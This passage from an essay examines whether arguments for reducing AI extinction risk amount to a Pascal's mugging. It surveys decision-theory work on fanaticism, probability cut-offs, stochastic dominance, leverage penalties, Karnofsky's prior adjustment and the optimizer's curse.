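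To show how small Matthews's 10^-66 is, Alexander imagined a researcher about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence. In that same second, a tornado carries the man off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, while a newspaper reports that Trump and Sanders have tied for the presidency and the ticket in his pocket wins the lottery for the second time running. Alexander's rough estimate of the chance of all this is 10^-65. A donation with a 10^-66 chance of helping would be ten times less likely to work than that. The comparison shows that 10^-66 is too low, but it gives no reason to raise Matthews's other figure, 10^-17. At those odds, counting only the eight billion people now alive, a $1,000 donation would save less than a ten-millionth of a life on average, so it is worth making only if one also counts the 10^52 future lives. Alexander wrote that one has to stretch credulity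 to find numbers for which Bostrom's argument fails. He is probably right, but Matthews was objecting precisely to an argument that works at almost any probability. The charge about stakes therefore depends on the difference probability, because the people alive today are reason enough for an act that has a decent chance of averting a disaster.

The charge about say-so survives as well, and a rejoinder under the heading *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* explains why. A mugger who offers a finite sum succeeds only if his victim accepts a probability high enough to make the deal worthwhile. The victim's mistake may then be a prior that is far too high; the rejoinder's example of a silly one is 1 in 2,000. Replying "but I think it's 10 per cent" therefore doesn't answer the charge, because the victim of a successful mugging would also think the probability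 was high enough. Brennan does offer something better than the bare figure. Some AI developers say that their product might kill everyone, and engineers who work on sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines don't say this about theirs. This is evidence, but its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people in that position would say such a thing if it were true than if it were false. Evans, who thought the developers had money and self-regard at stake, would have put the ratio close to one.

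## What decision theory proves about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Pascal loses his wallet because he multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Philosophers have looked for a rule that stops this multiplication when the numbers become extreme without causing problems elsewhere, but they haven't found one. Every consistent way of ranking gambles either lets a large enough payoff outweigh any odds or has some other consequence that most people would reject. Most of this work is not about AI, but it bears directly on the objection that the argument about an intelligence explosion depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

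### Sums that do not converge

Suppose there is an endless list of hypotheses about an act, where the nth has a probability of 1 in 2^n and, if it is true, the act saves 3^n lives. The first hypothesis adds 1.5 lives to the expected value, the second 2.25 and the third 3.375, and the total grows without limit. If the act instead kills people under every second hypothesis, the running total goes 1.5, −0.75, 2.625, −2.44 and swings more widely with each step. No number describes the value of such an act, so you cannot compare it with another act that has the same problem. Yudkowsky described this problem, in which payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink. If the act saved only n lives under the nth hypothesis, the sum would converge to 2.

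Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if an agent has a prior like Solomonoff's and a computable utility function, its expected utility cannot converge unless the function has both an upper and a lower limit. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome.) The agent in the proof has tested its surroundings a finite number of times. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and some computable function sets a floor under those probabilities. For an input that the agent has not tried, B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Some hypotheses have payoffs that grow as fast as B, while their probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many of them have a payoff larger in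 size than one divided by their probability. Each of these adds or subtracts at least 1 in the expected utility sum, so the sum cannot converge.

The proof applies to any act whose result the agent has not yet observed, so it gives no reason to single out worries about AI. A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), lists some possible repairs. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than its own perceptions. De Blanc thought the simplest repair might be to limit utility.

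### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that trouble also arises without infinite sums, from a finite list of simple gambles. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by only a tenth of a per cent, so each looks worth taking. After 693 trades your chance of living has fallen below a half, and after 4,603 it is below 1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

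Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such gambles must have at least one of three features.

- It is reckless: for any sure good, and any probability however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that the tiny chance of it is better. Most other philosophers call this fanaticism.
- It is timid: at some point it allows you to refuse a slightly lower probability of a larger payoff, no matter how much larger the payoff is.
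- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the same steps as the devil example. If a theory is not timid, then for any ticket you hold, there is a better one with a slightly lower probability of a larger payoff. Starting from a certain payoff, a finite number of these swaps can take you down to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is fanatical.

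Beckstead and Thomas leave non-transitivity largely to others. Few people choose it, because someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the final one, would pay a small fee for every swap and another to get back to the first ticket. Most of the argument is therefore about whether fanaticism or timidity is worse.

A timid theory has to reject some changes that look like obvious improvements, even though the theory itself sounds like common sense. Suppose you have a raffle ticket with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Suppose the ticket is then changed in small steps. After the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This is plainly better, since at worst it saves one fewer life.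 After the second, a winning ticket saves 100,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 998 the rest of the time. After 1,000 such steps, it saves 10^1003 lives 99 per cent of the time and nobody the rest of the time. The ticket now gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of lives, which the theory considers no better than the original, so the theory has to reject at least one of the steps.

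Timid theories also make distant events matter in odd ways. Suppose there is an even chance that a thousand happy people live in a galaxy we cannot reach. You have two options. The first gives you a tiny probability of creating a thousand happy people here, but only if that galaxy is empty. The second gives you more than a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. The second looks far better. But if you count everyone in the universe, the first gives a slightly higher chance that at least a thousand people exist somewhere, and a theory that is timid at those numbers will not rank the second above it. This is only because of the people in the other galaxy, whom you cannot affect.

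### The case for fanaticism, and why it is unstable

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Harris gives an example in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*. You have £1,500 to donate. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will very probably save a life with your money. Another hopes to run computer simulations of brains that could let valuable lives continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would judge the second charity the better choice if success would be good enough.

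Wilkinson's strongest argument uses the principle of stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that much or more, and for some payoff a higher chance. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket turns out better if the coin lands heads, but nobody has a reason to prefer it before the flip. Almost every decision theory rules out choosing a dominated gamble.

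Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, sets out the argument. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so there is some long shot that you do not think better than some safe option. You also don't know how well life went for people in the ancient Indus Valley. If your uncertainty about this is wide enough, adding the value of those lives to both options can make the long shot stochastically dominate the safe one, and you have to prefer it. Yet you also know that if archaeologists told you exactly how those lives went, you would stop preferring the long shot, whatever they had found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

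Russell's answer is that a fanatic has the same problem. A fanatic must allow for gambles like the St Petersburg game, in which you flip a coin until it lands heads and win 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth more than any prize it can pay. If two such games are played independently and one has slightly higher prizes, that one is better. But once you learn what it paid, that prize is finite and so worth less than the other game, still unplayed. So the fanatic also prefers an option while knowing that any possible discovery would reverse the preference. Wilkinson's premises therefore cannot all be true, and the argument fails as it stands.

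The argument from distant galaxies has a similar flaw. It assumes that if one option is better than another, it stays better when you add the same distant events to both. Russell shows that this conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let W be the number of lives a St Petersburg game yields. Gambles X and Y each have the same odds as W, but with every outcome one life smaller, so W is better than either. Two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should then be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can both be determined by the original game and one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields 2W − 1, and if it lands tails they swap. X and Y still have the right odds, and together they always yield 2W lives, exactly as many as the two copies of W that were supposed to be better.

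None of this refutes fanaticism, and Russell says he does not know whether it is true. If the principle about distant events is limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, the contradiction disappears and the argument for fanaticism works again. But it is hard to find a reason to believe the limited principle that isn't also a reason to believe the general one. For AI risk, this means that people can be moved by 10^52 future lives at any odds, however small, or refuse to be, without making a logical mistake.

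### A limit on utility

A limit on utility deals with both de Blanc's sums and the devil. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion times as much as saving one person, then a chance below one in a trillion can never be better than saving one person for sure. Beckstead and Thomas show that expected value theory is fanatical if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

It is hard to say why value would have such a limit, or where the limit would be. A person might get less and less from each additional century of life, but it is much less plausible that saving the billionth person from a fire does less good than saving the first, and most forms of utilitarianism deny it. A limit would also make the value of our actions depend, again, on what happens in distant galaxies. If enough good things had already happened there, the world's value would be close to its maximum, and lifting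 hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to hurt less when it follows many others. For someone worried about catastrophe, this lower limit may matter more than the upper one.

Ordinary caution does not supply the limit. Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven, but only an extreme form of this preference would stop them from choosing a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person gives a chance of success less weight than its probability, perhaps by squaring it. A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^52 lives then counts as a 10^-40 chance, which is still worth as much as saving 10^12 lives for certain. Her theory therefore avoids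 fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* considers theories of this kind as a solution to a different problem, in which we could never say how any two of our options compare morally.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

A more direct solution is to ignore very improbable outcomes, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested for the St Petersburg game in 1714. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should count sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. His reason is that those who maximise expected utility would sometimes needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door".

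As it stands, the rule fails because every outcome is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. If you flip a coin 30 times, each possible sequence has a probability of less than one in a billion, so someone who ignores probabilities that small would have to ignore everything that could happen. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This works for the coin flips, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including tail discounting, leads either to fanatical verdicts or to preferences that run in a circle. Letting the cut-off vary with the situation only brings back one of these problems.

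In cases like the one Matthews described, the effect of ignoring improbable outcomes depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a donation raises this by 10^-17. With or without the donation, survival and extinction are both far too probable to ignore, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes removes neither, and 10^-17 multiplied by 10^52 lives still outweighs the alternatives. Trimming the ends of the distribution doesn't help, since both outcomes remain. But if you divide the possibilities into those where the donation makes the difference and those where it doesn't, the first group has a probability of 10^-17, so the rule removes it and the donation becomes worthless. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no rule that ignores the improbable can avoid this kind of dependence. According to *Summary: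 Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting protects people from muggings, but defends concern for the far future even for those who discount.

It is also unclear where the cut-off should be. Suggestions for AI risk include 1 in 10,000 and one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt against very long odds is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice whatever for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. It also describes the temptation to ignore a probability of 10^-20 altogether. One in a million and 10^-20 are fourteen orders of magnitude apart, and the mathematics of probability provides no natural cut-off between them. Any cut-off also has strange implications for the chances on either side of it. If yours is one in a billion, you should devote your life to saving 10^52 lives when the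 chance of success is just above that, but spend nothing on it when the chance is just below.

A low cut-off gives less protection than it seems to. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would still accept the devil's first 13,808 trades, which reduce a certain year of life to a one-in-a-million chance, and refuse only the next. A high cut-off can exclude too much, because small chances add up. If 100,000 donors each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of averting a disaster, each should not donate under a one-in-a-million rule. Under the same rule, a fund that pools the same donations should go ahead, because its chance is about 1 in 10,000.

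### Stochastic dominance and an uncertain background

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, derives a cut-off rather than stipulating one. He proposes that an option is rational if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. On its own, this rule is far too permissive. It lets you prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand, because the first gives a slightly better chance of saving somebody. But Tarsney finds that the rule becomes much stricter once you account for how little you know about the rest of the world.

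To explain this, he imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, who must choose between 100 years of happy life for sure and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. He then adds a box that will later give Methuselah a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy, often in the thousands. For any total Methuselah might hope to reach, the sure option gets him there if the box leaves him up to 100 years short, and the gamble, when it succeeds, gets him there if the box leaves him up to 1,500 years short. The box's numbers are so spread out that, near any total, each band of 100 years is about equally likely. The box is therefore about 15 times as likely to leave him within 1,500 years of the total as within 100, and because the gamble succeeds a tenth of the time, it is about 1.5 times as likely as the sure option to make up the shortfall. The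 gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching every total, so he has no reason left to refuse it.

Anyone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe has a box like this, because nobody knows how much good there is already. Tarsney tests the effect with a modest amount of uncertainty, supposing you are 95 per cent sure of the background total to within 500 lives either way. You have an option with a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and some chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25 per cent, and stochastic dominance requires you to take it above about 25.2 per cent, so the two rules almost agree. If the option might save 2,000 people instead, its expected value is positive above 0.025 per cent, but dominance requires you to take it only above 0.3 per cent, which is 12 times as high. The rules disagree more as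 the payoff gets larger and its probability smaller.

Even for astronomical payoffs, there is a probability below which you are no longer required to take the long shot. A payoff can only help by lifting total value past a given level, so once it is large enough to do that, making it larger doesn't matter. The long shot's probability of success must then outweigh the small but certain advantage of saving one life. That advantage is roughly one divided by the spread of your uncertainty about total value, measured in lives. Tarsney defines the spread as the width of the narrowest range that you think has a 50% chance of containing the true total. He considers a billion lives a safe minimum, which puts the cut-off at about 10^-9. He thinks the true spread is much larger, since we don't know how big the universe is, and the cut-off would then be lower. The cut-off also depends on what you give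 up. With a spread of a billion lives, it rises to about one in a million if the safe option saves a thousand lives instead of one. Tarsney therefore denies that there is any general threshold below which we may ignore a probability.

A familiar drawback of Tarsney's rule is that what you ought to do here depends on your uncertainty about galaxies you will never affect. He accepts this and uses Methuselah to make it seem less strange. The rule also gives the critics less than they might want, because below the cut-off it permits you either to refuse the long shot or to take it, so a donor who gives everything for a 10^-30 chance of saving 10^52 lives is not irrational by this standard.

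### Where the theories give different advice

These theories evaluate what an act changes, so the figure that matters is usually the difference probability. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a small chance of securing 10^52 future lives. Expected value theory favours the long shot at any probability above 10^-52. With a spread of a billion lives, Tarsney's rule favours it down to about 10^-9 and permits either choice below that. Someone who discounts small probabilities switches to the safe option at their chosen cut-off, provided they divide up the possibilities so that the chance of making a difference counts as small. If utility has a limit, the switch comes at a probability of one divided by that limit, measured in lives.

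Chances of 10 per cent and 1 per cent are above every cut-off suggested here. A limit on utility could still rule them out, but only if it were as low as a hundred lives. The case is less clear at one in a million, which is a thousand times higher than Tarsney's cut-off for a single life, about equal to his cut-off for a thousand lives, and below the 1 in 10,000 that some people would use. At the 10^-17 or 10^-20 that Matthews ridiculed, expected value theory requires the donation and Tarsney's rule does not.

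The disagreement becomes much smaller if only people now alive count. A long shot at saving all eight billion or so of them has a higher expected value than saving one person for certain only if its probability is above about 10^-10, which is within a factor of ten or so of Tarsney's cut-off. At lower probabilities, the safe option has the higher expected value, so nobody needs a special rule to resist the mugger.

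Even with 10^52 future lives included, the devil's paradox is weaker than it first appears. His trades are tempting because each one multiplies the payoff by ten, which is possible only if payoffs can grow without limit. If payoffs stop at 10^52 lives and each trade cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent, it takes about 46,000 trades to get from one certain life to a 10^-20 chance of 10^52 lives. If the payoff grows at a constant rate, it grows by only 0.26 per cent per trade. A moderately cautious person could refuse such a trade without being timid in any troubling sense. So under Beckstead and Thomas's theorem, no one has to choose between fanaticism and absurdity over Bostrom's 10^52 lives unless they also take seriously the possibility of far larger payoffs.

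Real acts can fall on either side of these cut-offs. A law that reduced a 10 per cent risk of extinction to 9.9 per cent would have a difference probability of one in a thousand, which is high enough to pass every cut-off above. Whether a donation that reduced the same risk by 10^-17 would pass depends on which theory is right.

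## Prior probabilities and the evidence needed to overcome them

All of these cut-offs take the probability as given. Another response is to argue that the mugger's story becomes less probable the more lives it involves. If the prior falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, he gains nothing by raising the number, and expected value theory can stay as it is. But anyone who sets a prior that low has to explain where it comes from and what evidence would change their mind.

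### Hanson's leverage penalty

In the comments under *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky objected to the simplest rule, that an event is less probable the more harm it would do. He argued that harm doesn't in itself make an event less likely. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths were improbable. Small events can also have enormous effects, as when the first self-copying molecule formed in the ancient seas.

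The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better rule in the same thread. Even if it is not improbable that many people get hurt, a random person who claims to control whether they do is unlikely to be right. Yudkowsky reasoned that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so nearly all of them must be among the people affected. Someone who knows nothing about their own position should therefore think it extremely unlikely that they are the one who decides.

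*Pascal's Muggle* turns this into a formula. It assumes that at most ten people share control over an outcome, and that at most ten such decisions settle any one person's fate. A person drawn at random then has at most a 100 in X chance of controlling the fates of X people. Under this "leverage penalty", the mugger's stakes are multiplied by X and his probability is divided by X, so the number of lives cancels out.

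One commenter asked what happens if the mugger threatens to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Pigs don't make decisions like this one, so under a rule that counts only decision-makers, your being the person who decides their fate is not improbable, and the penalty disappears. Yudkowsky's 2013 version can avoid this by counting every point in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person. Very few points can have unique control over 3^^^3 others, so the penalty applies even when the victims are pigs. But this version requires you to think of yourself as a random draw from all the causes in the universe, which is harder to justify than a random draw from people.

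### Why 10^-68 is not hopeless

Yudkowsky works through an example to show that arguments about the far future can survive a penalty like this. He uses 10^80, a figure for the number of atoms, as a very loose stand-in for the centuries of life that the galaxies we can reach could support if an intelligence explosion goes well. About 10^11 people have lived on Earth so far, for a century or less each. If those people control what happens to all the rest, and up to ten decisions can settle each fate, the prior probability of being in the controlling group is 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

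Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 226 bits multiply them by about 10^68, which is enough to overcome this prior. Your eyes send your brain about a megabit per second. Hardly any of the 10^80 centuries would include the experience of sitting in an ordinary room on Earth before anyone had left the solar system, so looking around the room makes it overwhelmingly likely that you are an early human. Overcoming the prior implied by Bostrom's 10^52 future lives takes only about 133 bits.

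Anyone who accepts that they live on Earth in the twenty-first century has already accepted most of the improbability of being unusually important among early humans. Suppose 10,000 of the 10^11 early humans make a major contribution to the project that saves the galaxies. A given early human has a 1 in 10 million chance of being one of them, so believing that you are one takes about 23 more bits of evidence.

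I think the arithmetic is right, but critics are asking a broader question. It shows that early humans can tell they are early if the future is enormous. It doesn't show that the future will be enormous, because you would see the same room if humanity were going to die out next century. A commenter on the 2007 post noticed that adjusting the prior in this way leads to the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. You would be very unlikely to find yourself among the first 10^11 people if 10^80 centuries of life were still to come, but it would be unsurprising if humanity ended soon, so being early counts heavily against a long future. Some philosophers reply that a world with more people deserves a higher prior, since more of its inhabitants could have been you, and that the two effects then cancel. There is no agreement on who is right.

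The doomsday argument is an awkward argument for worrying less about AI. It removes the 10^80 centuries from the calculation by making an early end to humanity more probable, and the eight billion people alive today would still be at risk.

You could also keep the penalty by supposing that our descendants run simulations of their ancestors. If there are 10^20 simulated views of your room for every real one, seeing the room is much weaker evidence that you are in a position to affect the galaxies. Yudkowsky accepts that this would dilute your expected influence, but notes that it could still be large. The leverage penalty doesn't require you to believe in the simulations.

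### A prior that no evidence can overcome

The penalty gives absurd results for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the prior probability that he can is one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky while people in the street scream. You still refuse, because you would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence, and no human being can take in that much. Yudkowsky's ceiling for a century of sensory evidence is a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power of 10^26, which he calls absurdly generous. Long before you reached that ceiling, a fault in your own brain would explain what you saw better than the mugger's claim would.

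A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute finds a set of simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. You work out that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Everyone on Earth today could then affect a googolplex of lives, so you tell her that the equations must be wrong. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. This is a serious objection, since a rule is flawed if it lets you reject a physical theory because of how many people it would allow to exist.

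The Muggle's behaviour is less absurd than his beliefs. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability that he will save N people then rises from 1 in N to a billion in N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so you should hand over the five dollars. You should do the same if he promises far more lives, because what you pay depends on the strength of his evidence and not on how much he promises. Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious", since you would be paying a man you are almost certain is lying.

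The leverage penalty also makes you too willing to pay before there is any evidence. A 1 in N chance of saving N people is worth one life in expectation, so you would gladly pay the mugger five dollars for it. There is a similar offer for every N, each worth one life, so the sum over all of them still doesn't converge. To fix this, Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity.

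If the sky opened, Yudkowsky would conclude that he had set the prior wrongly. Someone with sound priors should never assign a specific claim a probability of 10^-100 and then come across strong evidence for it. If that happens, it is more sensible to rethink the prior than to multiply by the likelihood ratio and settle on 10^-90. However, the mugger has to produce the evidence, and can't get the same result by asking you to imagine the sky opening and work backwards from how you would react. Yudkowsky admits that this is logically incoherent, but excuses it because people have limited computing power. He called the proposal "weak even by my standards" and the problem "wide-open".

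An intelligence explosion on Earth would involve far fewer people than a googolplex. The leverage penalty applies to the claim that a few people control the outcome, so it lowers the difference probability but not the event probability, because whether AI systems can speed up AI research does not depend on how many people would be affected. Even someone who claimed sole control over the fates of all eight billion people now alive would need only about 33 bits of evidence to overcome the penalty. The head of an AI company might get most of that evidence from her job title, although the title is no evidence that her decisions would work.

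A less formal version of the penalty starts from the fact that many people have wrongly believed that the fate of the world depended on them, so perhaps anyone who believes it now should assume that they are deluded too. Yudkowsky objects that nothing could then overturn this assumption, because you can dismiss any further evidence as another delusion. He thinks people who argue this way accept a prior of one in a million without question and then question everything that could overcome it. He is right that a fair test has to examine both the prior and the evidence against it. But the many mistaken people are evidence about how far to trust a feeling of importance. Overcoming that prior takes evidence that a deluded person would be unlikely to have, such as measurements that other people can check.

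### The most influential century

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, made a related argument with much smaller numbers in a 2019 essay, "Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?" He calls one time more influential than another if someone who cares about the long-run future would rather give extra resources to like-minded people living in the first time than in the second. If civilisation lasts n centuries, and you know nothing else about them, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in n. If it lasts a million years, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

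Overcoming that prior takes only about 13 bits of evidence, but MacAskill doubted that the arguments for our special position are strong enough to provide that much. He also pointed out that people have become better able to steer the long-run future as their knowledge has grown, and if that trend continues, our successors will be better placed to do so than we are. He acknowledged that the present is unusual in some ways, since economic growth this fast cannot last for many thousands of years.

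Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that the prior should not be spread evenly over all centuries. Some of the events that would make a century decisive, such as extinction, can happen only once and leave little or nothing to influence afterward, so early centuries are more likely to be the important ones. Ord suggested a prior that does not depend on how long the future will be. It is along the lines of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n trials a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. The chance for this century is then about 1 in 2,000 if we count from the origin of our species, about 2,000 centuries ago, or about 1 in 100 if we count from the beginning of agriculture, about 100 centuries ago.

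In a later reply in the journal *Analysis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and that neither the argument from the number of centuries nor the argument from the trend succeeds. Even if both did, they would do little to show that an intelligence explosion is a Pascal's mugging. MacAskill's question matters most to someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it for later. A century can be worth a great deal of effort without being the most influential. Before counting any evidence, the chance that a given century is among the 100 most influential out of 10,000 is already 1 in 100.

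### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who write down a formula, fill it with guesses and give to whichever charity comes out highest. Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By the formula, you should let the child drown, because it gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

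Karnofsky's remedy resembles the way a beer-rating site, BeerAdvocate, ranked its beers. The site added ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars scores 4.70. The beer with the lower average ranks well ahead because there is much more evidence for it. The choice of ten imaginary reviews is a judgement call, and he believed that the site's rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

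Charities don't have thousands of reviews, so his version for them uses normal distributions (bell curves). Your prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 1 is the typical spread in value among the things you might do. You then get an estimate, x, with a normally distributed error. Dario Amodei, who later led the AI company Anthropic, worked out the result for GiveWell. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

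Karnofsky supposed that the mugger's estimate, x, has a standard error as large as the estimate. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/x^2, so the weighted average is x/(1 + x^2). This adjusted value is 0.5 if x is 1, about 0.1 if x is 10, and about 0.01 if x is 100. Once x is above 1, a larger promise makes the mugger's offer worth less. Karnofsky thought this fitted common sense, because a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than a threat from the same man to harm 3^^^3 people.

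The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the standard error stays at 1, the adjusted value is x/2, so a claim ten times as large is still worth ten times as much. If the error is as large as x, the estimate provides hardly any evidence, because you are only about 1.65 times as likely to receive it if the true value is x as if it is zero. The formula therefore heavily discounts a big claim that has no support but barely reduces one that someone has measured properly.

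The fall in the adjusted value of the mugger's offer towards zero also depends on using a normal prior. Critics objected that extremely good actions may be much more common than a normal distribution allows. A normal prior puts the chance that an action is ten standard deviations better than average at about 10^-23, which is very hard to believe of something as varied as charity. In the tail of a Cauchy distribution, actions ten times as good are only ten times as rare. With a Cauchy prior scaled so that half of all actions are worth between −1 and 1, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95, however much the mugger promises. The leverage penalty has the same effect because it also makes the prior fall exactly as fast as the stakes rise. If actions ten times as good are less than ten times as rare, the adjusted value grows with the promise, so the mugger can again win by promising enough.

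Karnofsky answered that the basic idea did not require a normal distribution. He was right about the advice to trust rough estimates less, but the result that larger claims are worth less does require one. He also said that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

Choosing the prior is harder still. For a deworming charity, it could be the average for other deworming charities, for health charities or for all charitable spending, and GiveWell had none of those figures. For an intelligence explosion, a sceptic might start from the record of failed predictions of doom and a believer from past accelerations in economic growth. Much of their disagreement would come from that choice.

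### The optimizer's curse

When you pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if all the estimates are unbiased. Suppose 100 charities are equally good, and you have an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 2.5 on average, because the top-ranked charity is probably one you overestimated by chance. With 1,000 charities, the average overestimate is about 3.2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and the standard correction is to adjust each estimate towards a prior. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal judgements are also vulnerable, because they too involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

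The errors can be much larger than the safety margins people allow for. In 2010 MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, recommended a charity that spent 74 per cent of its money on deworming programmes. A standard reference work put the cost of deworming at $3.4 for each year of healthy life gained. Even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, he argued, the cost would be only $4.6, which was still excellent. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell reports that its staff later found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates. Because of spreadsheet mistakes, the $3.4 figure was too low by a factor of nearly 100.

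People who compared many causes and chose AI risk because it had the highest expected value should therefore expect to have overestimated that value. Estimates of what a small donation achieves are especially vulnerable, since Matthews's two figures for the effect of $1,000 differ by 49 orders of magnitude. The curse affects the probability of an intelligence explosion less, because nobody picked that event from a list for being the most probable. But people who already find the idea alarming may still choose the model that makes it look most likely.

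### What Karnofsky did not claim

In 2013 a critic on LessWrong objected that Karnofsky's prior would commit him to absurdly low probabilities for particular events. Karnofsky denied this. His prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and two actions can be closer in value than they look without any event having an absurdly low probability. Suppose you compare a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives with a 50% chance of saving one. You may have overestimated the 10^-10, but you may also have overlooked the further effects of saving one person, who might help others, including some small chance of an enormous benefit.

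Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a tiny prior probability prevents evidence from changing your mind. If you picked a random whole number between 1 and 10^100 and announced it, he would believe you immediately, even though the prior probability of that number was 10^-100. The same reasoning applies to his sequence of coin flips. The Muggle is unreasonable for assigning a prior so low that no observation could overcome it. One in a googolplex is that low, but 10^-100 is not.

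Karnofsky did not object to maximising expected value as a goal, and he agreed that his adjustment does not rule out charities that work to prevent human extinction. In his view, it rules out a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and gives no strong reason to think it can make a difference. This is much narrower than the Pascal's mugging objection that people now make. It applies to the MIRI supporters who told him that any chance of success would be enough, but not to someone who has a good argument that a particular measure would work.

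### The chance that the argument is wrong

Priors can also be too low. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined safety arguments that give a disaster a minute probability. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would produce a black hole that could destroy the Earth. An estimated risk of one in a billion holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

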